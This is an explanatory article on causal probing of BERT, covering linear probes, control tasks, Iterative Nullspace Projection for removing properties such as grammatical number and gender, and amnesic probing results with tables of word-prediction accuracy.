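# Causal probing of BERT: removing and altering properties in a masked language model's representations

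## BERT, probes and the difference between encoding a property and using it

Causal probing is a family of methods for finding out whether a language model uses information that its internal vectors contain. A researcher picks a property of a word or sentence, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, alters that property in the vectors as the model runs, and compares the model's predictions before and after. A shift in the expected direction is evidence that the model relied on the property. The methods grew out of probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict the property from the vectors without changing the model's computation. Researchers developed or first tested most causal probing methods on BERT, a model that fills in missing words and that they had already studied closely.

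### How BERT fills in a missing word

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described BERT, a network they had built at Google. BERT first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per token. BERT-base, the version used in most causal probing work, has 12 layers, 768 numbers per vector and 110 million parameters; BERT-large has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per vector. An eight-token sentence yields 96 vectors in BERT-base, one for each token at each layer, not counting those for the markers that BERT adds at the edges of a text. The vector for one token at one layer is called a representation, written h.

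Information moves between tokens through attention. For each token, a layer computes a set of weights over all the tokens in the text, forms a weighted average of their transformed vectors, and adds the result to the token's own vector. A small network then processes each vector separately. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so a word's vector can include information from the words both before and after it. Devlin and colleagues compared BERT with an OpenAI model of matching size, GPT, in which a token could draw only on the tokens before it.

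Two-way attention rules out the usual training task of predicting the next word, because that word is already in the input. Devlin and colleagues instead picked 15 percent of the tokens at random and trained BERT to recover them from the rest. They replaced 80 percent of the picked tokens with a special token, [MASK], replaced 10 percent with random tokens, and left 10 percent unchanged. They mixed the three cases because [MASK] does not occur in the texts that people later give the model. The training text, about 3.3 billion words, came from English Wikipedia and a collection of books.

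To predict a masked word, an output layer turns the last vector at that position into a score s_w for every vocabulary item w, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(s_w) / Σ_v exp(s_v)

The output layer receives only the vector of 768 numbers at the masked position. Any information from the rest of the sentence that affects the prediction must have reached that vector through attention, so the vector is a convenient place to intervene.

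### The agreement task

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door". "Locks" fits the gap and "lock" does not, because an English verb agrees in number with its subject, here "boy". The noun nearest to the gap, "keys", is a distractor. It is plural but does not affect the verb's form, so a model that followed the rule "agree with the most recent noun" would wrongly choose "lock".

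In the agreement task, a model passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. For *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) collected about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and tested LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. Most of the sentences are easy, and even a network that received only the nouns, in order, got about 95 percent of the verbs right. The sentences with distractors (which Linzen and colleagues call agreement attractors) are the most informative part of the test, because the nearest-noun rule fails whenever the last noun before the verb is a distractor.

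Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, adapted the task to BERT by masking only the verb and supplying the rest of the sentence. He dropped the Wikipedia sentences with "is" and "are", where a word after the verb can reveal its number. BERT-base chose the right form in 96 to 97 percent of the remaining sentences that had one to four distractors. On constructed sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, such as "the boy with the keys", it scored 85 percent, the same as human participants in an earlier experiment.

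It is less clear how much these scores reflect grammar. BERT-base's score fell to 83 percent when Goldberg replaced the content words in the test sentences with random ones of the same kind. In *Does BERT really agree?*, Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022) disrupted the lexical patterns template by template and found that BERT generalised well on simple templates but failed with as little as one distractor. The test is also lenient because it compares only two verb forms. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) replaced this with a comparison over all words of the same part of speech, 1,468 on average. Some of these weaknesses are acceptable for causal probing, which needs only a task that requires the property and that BERT usually gets right. But the lexical results make it slightly less certain that the task requires number, since BERT may rely partly on familiar word pairings.

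### What a probe measures

A probe is a classifier that predicts a property Z from representations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the procedure: run the model on labelled sentences, collect the vectors from some layer, train a classifier to map each vector to its label, and measure its accuracy on sentences outside the training set. The model stays frozen throughout. For grammatical number the simplest probe is linear:

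p(Z = singular | h) = σ(θᵀh + b)

Here θ is a list of 768 weights, one for each number in h; b is a constant; and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only θ and b. Other probes put one or more hidden layers between the vector and the label, so they can detect patterns that no weighted sum captures.

High accuracy shows that a classifier of the chosen kind can recover the property from the vectors. Researchers have often taken it to show more. Belinkov lists papers that treat it as a sign of the "quality" of the representations, or of how the model does its job, frequently without defining the terms. Whether 87.8 percent is a good score depends on how common the most frequent label is and on the same probe's accuracy on the vectors of an untrained network, which can itself be high.

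### Why a readable property may be an unused one

The argument against inferring use from accuracy starts with the fact that the probe is trained after BERT's training ends and that its score does not depend on BERT's predictions. In "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", a probe on the vector for "keys" should easily detect that the word is plural. But a model must ignore that information to choose a verb that agrees with "boy".

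It is not even certain that accuracy reflects something the model has learned about the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that probes can learn meaningless labels. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45, the same number of labels as in their part-of-speech task, and kept each word's label fixed in all its occurrences. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising which word carries which label. On vectors from ELMo, a predecessor of BERT, the probes scored as follows (accuracy in percent):

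| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on a linguistic task minus its accuracy on a control task with randomly assigned labels. (In causal probing, the same word means how little an intervention changes properties other than its target.) The probe with a hidden layer was barely more accurate than the linear probe on parts of speech but far more accurate on the control task, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but more selective on the second, perhaps because word identity is easier to decode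 from the first.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that has learned the task. They define what a representation h encodes about a property Z as their mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which is the drop in uncertainty about Z once h is known. Under the mild assumption that no two words in context ever receive exactly the same vector, BERT's vectors determine the sentence and contain exactly as much information about Z as the sentence does. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe available because it gives the tightest estimate. The drawback is that almost any network that preserves its input then counts as encoding part of speech, though models can still differ in how easily a classifier extracts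 the property.

The same reasoning shows a weakness in control tasks, because a random label that depends only on the word can be recovered from any vector that identifies the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 percent on random labels, even though the paper's other tests had ranked it the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can account for such a score. Control tasks are still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, presents them as the check on probe accuracy. The dispute matters little to the question of whether BERT uses a property. Hewitt and Liang argue that accuracy may come from the probe itself, and Pimentel and colleagues argue that it was bound to be attainable, but under either view it does not show what BERT does with the property.

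Even if a sound probe can easily extract a property, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any answer, and then trained a probe for tense on the resulting vectors. For one network, the probe reached 82.8 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. When that network was instead trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, the probe reached 82.9 percent. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

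Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which an earlier model had learned from large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to the low sixties, but it stayed above chance and was still about the same whether or not tense could vary in the training data. They also built an artificial task in which the answer depended only on whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and they inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though it was irrelevant to the task. Networks with smaller vectors retained less of this information, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

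None of these networks was BERT, and the findings don't automatically apply to it. BERT is trained to predict any word in any text, and it is hard to name a grammatical property that would never help with that. It is more sensible to ask whether BERT uses a particular property from a particular layer for a particular prediction. Even then, BERT may encode the property without using it. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) reports probes on 36 vectors inside a BERT model that had to judge entailment. The results were compatible with the model storing the relation between two key words at any of 34 of those places, but could not establish whether the stored information played a causal role at any of them. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that a linear probe on BERT's last layer recognised the beginnings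 of phrases with 85 percent accuracy, yet deleting that information did not harm word prediction.

A failed probe is more informative than a successful one. If no classifier of a given kind can find a property in a vector, later layers cannot extract it from that vector with the same kind of computation. A successful probe shows only that the property can be extracted, which is necessary for the model to use it but not sufficient. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, therefore recommended studying what BERT relies on when it makes a prediction.

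### Altering the representation and running the rest of the model

Causal probing turns that aim into a procedure. Canby and colleagues describe the general form:

1. Run the model on a sentence x up to layer l and take the representation h, for instance the one at [MASK].
2. With the help of a probe for Z, change h into a new vector ĥ in which Z is different.
3. Put ĥ in the place of h and run the remaining layers, from l + 1 to the output, without changing any of the model's weights.
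4. Compare the new predictions, P(· | x, do(Z)), with the original ones, P(· | x).

The notation do(Z) comes from the study of causation, where it marks a variable that an experimenter has set rather than observed. Concept removal, do(Z = 0), is meant to leave no trace of the property's value in the vector, while a counterfactual intervention, do(Z = z′), is meant to make the vector encode a different value. If BERT uses the number encoded in h to predict the verb in the example, removing number should weaken its preference for "locks" over "lock", ideally until the two are equally likely. Setting the number to plural should reverse the preference, so a successful intervention would make BERT favour the ungrammatical "The boy with the keys lock the door".

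A reversal is more specific evidence than a decline, because almost any damage to a vector can make predictions worse, while only a few changes will move probability from one verb form to the other. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) applied the same logic to a less obvious property than number. It altered what BERT's vectors encode about relative clause boundaries, one layer at a time, and measured whether BERT predicted the verb's form more or less accurately. The word "counterfactual" is slightly loose here. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026), which applies the scheme to left-to-right models, notes that in the strict theory of causation a counterfactual re-evaluates a system under the same randomness, whereas these experiments replace one vector with another and are better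 described as interventions.

We can tell from BERT's predictions whether it uses Z only if the intervention changed Z and little else. If ĥ still encodes number in a form the probe missed, an unchanged prediction doesn't show that BERT ignores number. If the intervention also disturbed the verb's tense or meaning, the prediction may have changed for reasons unrelated to number.

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes causal probing from diagnostic and behavioural probing. Diagnostic probing trains classifiers on frozen representations to find out what they can extract. Behavioural probing, as in Goldberg's experiment, examines only the model's predictions on chosen sentences. It shows that BERT handles agreement, but not which vectors BERT uses to do so. Causal probing intervenes in the middle of the computation and observes the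 output. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) classifies research on syntax in much the same way.

Lasri and colleagues argue for combining three methods. A diagnostic probe is used to find where in the vectors grammatical number might be encoded, an agreement task provides a behaviour that requires number, and an intervention tests whether that behaviour depends on the encoding the probe found. If it does, they call the encoding functional, meaning that the model uses it. If the probe can recover number from the encoding but the model doesn't use it, the encoding is spurious.

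### Projection, subspace and nullspace

Step 2 of the procedure removes a property from a vector, most commonly with a geometric method. If vectors had three numbers instead of 768, each would be a point in a room, with two numbers for its position on the floor and one for its height, which is negative below floor level. Suppose that height encodes grammatical number, with singular above the floor and plural below. A linear probe with weights θ = (0, 0, 1) and b = 0 then uses only the height. It gives the point (2, 5, 3) a score of 3, for singular, and the point (2, 5, −3) a score of −3, for plural.

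The floor is the probe's nullspace, the set of all points h for which θᵀh is zero. It is a subspace, a flat region through the origin such as a line or a plane. Projecting a point onto the floor sets its height to zero and leaves its other coordinates unchanged, so (2, 5, 3) and (2, 5, −3) both become (2, 5, 0). The probe now gives them the same score, and no other classifier can tell them apart either, because they differed only in height. A counterfactual intervention would instead move the singular point through the floor to the plural side.

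In a real model the probe's direction is not one of the axes but a slanted mixture of all 768 coordinates. The operation is the same, and amounts to subtracting from h the part that lies along θ:

h′ = h − (θᵀh / ‖θ‖²) θ

Projecting out one direction leaves 767 of the 768 dimensions. In real representations, singular and plural words may also differ along other directions, so a second probe can still detect number after the first projection. The standard removal algorithm therefore trains a new probe after each projection and projects again.

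## Removing a property by repeated projection

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), the algorithm that alternates between training a probe and projecting out its direction. They developed it to make classifiers fairer rather than to study language models. For example, a company that sorts job applications with a text classifier may want decisions that do not depend on the applicant's gender. But the vectors that the classifier receives usually encode gender, often even after names and pronouns are deleted from the text. INLP removes such protected attributes from the vectors themselves. The method is not specific to gender, and Elazar and colleagues soon used it to remove grammatical properties from BERT.

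### Gradient reversal, the earlier method

Before INLP, the usual way to remove an attribute was adversarial training. An encoder turns a text into a vector, and a classifier predicts the wanted label from that vector. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict that attribute from the same vector, while the encoder learns to make the adversary fail. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) made such networks easy to train by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes vectors forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back from the adversary by −λ, so the encoder's weights move in the direction that increases the adversary's error. A larger λ strengthens this effect on the encoder.

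In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained an LSTM to predict the sentiment of tweets and used gradient reversal to hide each writer's race. The race labels in their dataset were inferred from location and wording. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0 percent, where guessing gives 50, so the removal looked complete. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the adversary's architecture on the same vectors, and it reached 56.0 percent. Without adversarial training the figure was 64.5 percent, so gradient reversal had removed only some of the information. Using five adversaries at once lowered the figure to 54.8 percent, but with ten the network no longer learned the sentiment task.

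Some of this leakage may have been specific to the dataset. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments. Classifiers that had beaten chance on the original collection of tweets fell to roughly chance on most new samples, and so did classifiers trained on an encoder that had no adversarial training. The paper did not re-examine race, for which Elazar and Goldberg had found 59.7 percent accuracy on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

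A more basic problem with gradient reversal for causal probing is that it retrains the encoder. A researcher who used it to test whether BERT relies on grammatical number would end up studying a different network. Elazar and colleagues gave this as a reason for choosing INLP, which changes only the vectors and leaves the model's weights alone.

### The algorithm

INLP starts from a set of vectors, each with a label for the property Z. Its aim is linear guardedness, the state in which no linear classifier predicts Z better than the constant guess of the most common label. For a property with two values, the procedure is:

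1. Train a linear probe to predict Z from the vectors, which gives a weight vector θ.
2. Form the projection matrix P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖², where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged.
3. Multiply all the vectors by P.
4. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and return to step 2, unless its accuracy has fallen to the majority rate.

As before, Ph is h minus its component along θ, so the probe's new score is zero whatever h was:

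θᵀPh = θᵀh − (θᵀh / ‖θ‖²) θᵀθ = θᵀh − θᵀh = 0

If the probe also has a constant b, every vector now scores b, and the probe gives the same answer for all of them.

Take vectors of two numbers, a probe with θ = (0.6, 0.8) and the vector h = (2, 1). The probe's score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Because θ has length 1, the component to delete is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The score of the new vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The matrix gives the same result:

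P = [ 0.64 −0.48 ; −0.48 0.36 ], Ph = (1.28 − 0.48, −0.96 + 0.36) = (0.8, −0.6)

The projection also shortened the vector, from a length of about 2.24 to 1. *Shielded Representations* (2023) lists this as a weakness of INLP, since enough projections shrink every vector to zero. In this example, a second projection would do so. BERT-base vectors have 768 dimensions, so it would take more projections to reduce them to zero.

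INLP deletes directions faster when a property has more than two values. A linear probe for k values has k weight vectors, which form the rows of a matrix W. Each round of INLP projects onto the nullspace of W, where all k scores are zero, and so deletes up to k directions. When Elazar and colleagues removed 12 coarse parts of speech from BERT's last layer, they deleted 264 directions in 22 rounds.

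The rounds do not undo one another. Suppose that training starts from θ = 0 and minimises a convex loss, as is standard for linear probes. Each training step adds a multiple of some training vector to θ, so the finished θ is a weighted sum of training vectors. In the second round all of those vectors lie in the nullspace of the first probe, and any weighted sum of them lies there too. The second probe's direction is therefore at right angles to the first. It follows that the order of the projections makes no difference, and that their product is itself a projection, onto the region where every probe in the series scores zero:

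P = I − Σᵢ θᵢθᵢᵀ / ‖θᵢ‖²

In practice, Ravfogel and colleagues recompute P in each round from all the stored directions. This prevents rounding errors from building up and gives a valid projection even if the probes are not exactly at right angles to each other.

Their published algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input. Elazar and colleagues instead stopped once a new probe scored within one percentage point of the majority rate on held-out data. Stopping too early can leave some of the property behind, but running longer deletes more of everything else. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* notes that 768 rounds on BERT would delete the whole space.

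### Why one projection is not enough

Ravfogel and colleagues say repetition is needed because multiple directions can each partly predict a property. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a second round can be necessary even when deleting one direction, if it were the right one, would have been enough.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) give a two-dimensional example in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*. S is a random number whose sign determines the property, say positive for singular and negative for plural. N is random noise unrelated to S, and the vector is (S + N, N). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which recovers S exactly, so its direction is (1, −1). Projecting that direction out leaves only the sum of the two numbers, S + 2N, which still contains S. If S and N both follow a standard normal distribution,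 the sign of the sum matches the sign of S about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A second round removes the sum too, leaving nothing. Setting the first number to zero would have removed the property in one step and kept the noise, giving (0, N).

The probe's direction is best for predicting the property, and it uses the second number to cancel the noise in the first. The best direction to delete is the one along which the two classes differ on average, which here is (1, 0). The two directions are the same only when the noise is not mixed into the coordinate that carries the property.

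Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, identify a related problem with the support vector machine (SVM), the type of linear classifier that Ravfogel and colleagues mainly used. An SVM places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. The boundary's direction therefore depends on the examples at the edges of the two groups and hardly at all on the rest, which may remain well separated after the projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead projected out the difference between the two class averages. On vectors for male- and female-associated words, one such projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6 percent, a result that took INLP 14 rounds. Later linear methods build on the same idea.

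The number of projection rounds is a poor measure of how many dimensions a property occupies. Ravfogel and colleagues inferred from their experiments that gender in word vectors spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions. Jin and colleagues show that rewriting the same vectors in different coordinates can change the number of rounds, even though no information is gained or lost. They built eight-dimensional vectors in which deleting two directions is enough to remove the property. Repeated projection removed two directions in the original coordinates but all eight in each of 200 skewed and stretched versions. Their result does not affect linear guardedness itself.

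### Gender in word vectors

The first experiment in *Null It Out* used GloVe word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Ravfogel and colleagues took the 7,500 words closest to each end of the line from "she" to "he", along with 7,500 neutral words. Before INLP, a linear SVM separated the two gendered groups perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3 percent.

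They also compared learned directions with hand-picked ones. After deleting ten directions defined by word pairs such as "woman" and "man", a linear classifier could still predict gender with 80.7 percent accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns its directions, lowered that to 54.4 percent. People choosing word pairs evidently miss some of the ways word vectors encode gender.

After the full 35 rounds, a nonlinear classifier with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. An SVM with a radial kernel, also nonlinear, was at chance on the same vectors, so one nonlinear classifier's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone. Nearby words also still indicated gender. Before INLP, the bias of a profession's vector had a correlation of 0.852 with the share of its hundred nearest neighbours that were biased the same way. Afterwards, the correlation with the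 neighbours' original bias was still 0.734.

Ravfogel and colleagues were puzzled to find that similarities between the projected vectors agreed better with human judgements of word similarity than those between the original vectors, with a correlation of 0.489 instead of 0.373 on a standard test. They suggested that gender had been distorting the original similarities. Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the experiment and found that most of the improvement came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when linear classifiers could hardly detect gender any more. They then made one projection along the difference of the class averages, followed by 34 along random directions. Over 500 runs, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average, and INLP's score lay within the range of those runs. Random projections alone gave a correlation of 0.447.

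The later rounds of INLP thus had about the same effect as random deletions. They also disturbed the vectors more than the single projection did. Of 120 nearest neighbours (three for each of 40 randomly chosen words), INLP replaced 43 and the single projection replaced 8. This is a serious concern for causal probing because the method treats a change in BERT's predictions as evidence about one property.

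### Occupations from biographies

BERT came into the last and most realistic experiment. The data came from De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, who had collected nearly 400,000 short English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. A classifier must predict the occupation from the text that follows the opening sentence, where the biography states it. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured bias for each occupation y by the difference in how often the classifier recognises women and men who hold it:

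Gap(y) = P(ŷ = y | woman, y) − P(ŷ = y | man, y)

Here ŷ is the predicted occupation. The gap is positive for nurses, for example, if the classifier recognises female nurses more often than male ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the gap tends to be larger in occupations with a higher share of women, so a classifier used in recruitment could worsen an existing imbalance. Deleting first names and gendered pronouns weakened this correlation only moderately, from 0.86 to 0.71 for a classifier that used averaged word vectors.

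Ravfogel and colleagues left the names and pronouns in the biographies. They ran each biography through BERT without further training, took the last-layer vector of the opening [CLS] token, and trained a linear classifier to predict the occupation from it. They then ran INLP with 300 SVMs and retrained the occupation classifier on the projected vectors. Each SVM learned to predict gender only among people in one randomly chosen occupation. Without this restriction, a classifier might still be able to predict gender among nurses, for example, even if it could not do so across the whole collection.

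| BERT vectors | Before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on occupations | 80.9% | 75.2% |
| Typical gap (root mean square over occupations) | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| Correlation of gap with share of women | 0.883 | 0.470 |

The typical gap fell by almost half, and accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points. This experiment alone does not show whether accuracy fell because the classifier could no longer use gender or because INLP had deleted up to 300 of BERT's 768 directions, most of which might have held other information. The rerun by Haghighatkhah and colleagues suggests that the number of directions was not the main cause. They deleted 28 directions, one difference of averages per occupation, and the classifier scored 75.2 percent with a gap of 0.083. When they used INLP, it scored 74.7 percent with a gap of 0.065.

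### What the guarantee covers

After INLP, every probe trained along the way gives a constant score, which follows from the algebra alone. Each round of projection also does limited damage. It moves a vector to the nearest point in the probe's nullspace, and the distance between two vectors changes by no more than the difference between their components along the deleted direction, so two words that the probe rates as equally masculine stay the same distance apart.

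INLP removes only what its probes found in their training data, so researchers have to test whether a fresh linear classifier would also fail. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for data of a different kind. INLP also does not guarantee that nonlinear classifiers will fail, and *MANCE* (2026) still lists it among the methods that target linearly decodable information. This limitation was acceptable for the occupation classifier, because a single linear layer received the projected vectors, and it is acceptable when researchers intervene just before a linear output layer. If they intervene in the middle of BERT, however, the later layers are nonlinear and might recover what a linear probe cannot.

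INLP also cannot separate a property from whatever correlates with it. Ravfogel and colleagues showed this in an experiment on tweets by varying how strongly the author's dialect, a stand-in for race, correlated with sentiment. When each dialect was equally common in happy and sad tweets, removing dialect information lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 76 to 75 percent. When 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones were in African-American English, removing it lowered accuracy from 84 to 67 percent, because the classifier had been using dialect to predict sentiment.

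INLP can remove more than the property it targets. For biographies represented by averaged word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues listed the words at either end of the first 15 directions that INLP found. The first direction separated "his" and "he" from "herself" and "she". The fourth had "Gordon" and "wind" at one end and "recipe" and "cookbooks" at the other, and the tenth had the numbers 82 and 92 at one end and "Twilight" and "Seth" at the other. Ravfogel and colleagues could not tell whether such directions reflect subtle differences in how people write about men and women or chance patterns in the data. Removing grammatical properties carries the same risk. Elazar and colleagues note that a word's position in the sentence correlates with its syntactic function, so removing the function may also remove some information about position.

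## Amnesic probing: what word prediction loses when a property is removed

Amnesic probing is causal probing by concept removal. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove a property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

Elazar and colleagues studied BERT-base-uncased, a version of BERT-base that ignores capital letters, and six properties of individual words:

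- Coarse part of speech has 12 labels, such as noun, verb and determiner.
- Fine part of speech has 45 labels, which also separate singular from plural nouns, for example.
- Dependency labels, of which there are 41, give a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object.
- Named-entity labels, of which there are 19, mark the names of people, organisations and the like.
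- Phrase start and phrase end have two values each, for whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one.

The labels for the first three properties came from an English treebank, a collection of sentences with grammatical annotations, and the labels for the others came from the OntoNotes corpus. Elazar and colleagues used 100,000 random tokens from these collections for training. In the main experiments, they projected BERT's last-layer vectors and passed the results to the output layer.

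They measured the effect in two ways. Accuracy is the share of words that BERT predicts correctly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the probabilities of all vocabulary items before the intervention, p, with those after it, p′:

D(p ‖ p′) = Σ_w p(w) log( p(w) / p′(w) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge, so it also detects changes that leave the top prediction the same.

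### The two controls

Deleting any directions may harm word prediction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated each experiment, deleting the same number of random directions as INLP had. If the random deletion did at least as much damage as INLP, they concluded that there was no evidence that BERT used the property.

To test whether INLP had also deleted information that merely correlates with the property, Elazar and colleagues restored the correct label. They assigned each value of the property a vector of 32 numbers, appended the right vector to each projected representation, and trained these vectors and an enlarged output layer while keeping the rest of the network frozen. If accuracy returned to its old level, the missing label was enough to explain the damage. Otherwise, INLP had removed something that the label could not replace.

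Matching BERT's original accuracy is a slightly easy test, because the model now has extra training and the label to help it. When Elazar and colleagues appended labels to vectors that they had not projected, accuracy rose 3 to 4 points above the original score. They also acknowledge that a correct label might make up for the loss of unrelated information, so a full recovery does not prove that the deletion removed only the target property. They note that BERT may have no representation of part of speech that is separate from other properties of the text, so removing only that property may not even be possible.

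"Amnesic Probing" does not rely on Hewitt and Liang's control task with random labels, because INLP would then delete the differences between individual words, which BERT needs to predict them. The paper still reports the test for completeness. Removing the random labels harmed word prediction less than removing the real properties did, but more than deleting random directions. Random deletion is therefore a fairly lenient control, since even directions that separate meaningless groups of words matter more to BERT than random ones.

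### Results when BERT can see the word

In the first experiment, BERT received the complete sentence, including the word it had to predict. Prediction is then mostly a matter of reproducing the input, and BERT is right about 94 percent of the time. This setting still matters because probing studies usually take their vectors from unmasked text. The results were as follows (all but the second column in percent):

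| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After random deletion | After INLP | With label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 | 96.06 |
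| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 | 96.93 |

The evidence is clearest for coarse part of speech. Deleting 264 random directions reduced accuracy by 4.5 points, while INLP reduced it by 32.2. The divergence was 0.36 after random deletion and 3.21 after INLP. With the label restored, accuracy reached 97.26 percent, about what one would expect from undamaged vectors given the same label. Named entities show a similar but smaller effect, with INLP reducing accuracy by 10.9 points and the random control by 1.4.

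Removing dependency labels caused the largest drop in accuracy, 87 points, but this is weak evidence that BERT uses them to predict words. Deleting 738 random directions, which leaves only 30 of the 768 dimensions, reduced accuracy to 12.31 percent, and accuracy after INLP was only about five points lower. Restoring the label brought accuracy back to just 73.78 percent, so INLP had also removed a good deal of other information. Elazar and colleagues attribute this partly to the large number of deleted directions.

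For fine part of speech, the gap between INLP and the random control is 44 points. But INLP must have deleted something useful besides part of speech, because accuracy recovered less fully than for coarse part of speech, even though a fine label carries more information. The gap may also depend on how long INLP runs. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that INLP needed more rounds and the random control did more damage than INLP.

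The probes detected phrase boundaries far more accurately than the 59 percent or so that constant guessing would give. Yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's word prediction, by 0.21 points for phrase starts and 0.32 for phrase ends. Elazar and colleagues found this surprising, since phrase boundaries are closely tied to sentence structure. They suggested that BERT might use the information in an earlier layer and no longer need it in the last.

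Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not track importance for word prediction (rank correlation about 0.085, p = 0.871). Six properties are too few to support a general claim, because the correlation would have to be close to 0.9 to reach conventional significance. The measure of importance, lost accuracy, is also doubtful, because it ranks the properties in exactly the same order as the number of directions deleted. Subtracting the accuracy lost to random deletion raises the correlation to about 0.58, which is still not significant. Phrase boundaries are better evidence that word prediction may not use a property that a probe can read, because they are a direct example of one, at least in the last layer.

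Elazar and colleagues do not rank the properties by importance. They caution that INLP erased a different share of the vector for each one, so the results do not show, for instance, that dependency labels matter more than part of speech.

### Results when the word is masked

Elazar and colleagues then repeated the experiments with [MASK] in place of each target word, as in most of BERT's training, using only the vector at the masked position. BERT now had to infer the word from its context, and its original accuracy fell to about 57 percent:

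| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After random deletion | After INLP | With label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 71.19 | 56.98 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 20.46 |
| Fine part of speech | 675 | 78.32 | 56.98 | 24.69 | 6.01 | 59.51 |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 84.40 | 56.98 | 54.55 | 33.28 | 66.49 |
| Named entity | 95 | 90.68 | 57.71 | 56.88 | 48.39 | 60.35 |
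| Phrase start | 35 | 85.53 | 57.71 | 57.46 | 56.89 | 60.97 |
| Phrase end | 52 | 83.21 | 57.71 | 57.27 | 56.19 | 60.80 |

The count of 820 deleted directions is higher than the 768 dimensions of the space, so some of the directions must have been redundant. The count includes one direction for each of 41 labels in each of 20 rounds. A set of 820 random directions would almost certainly span all 768 dimensions, so deleting them turns every vector into zeros.

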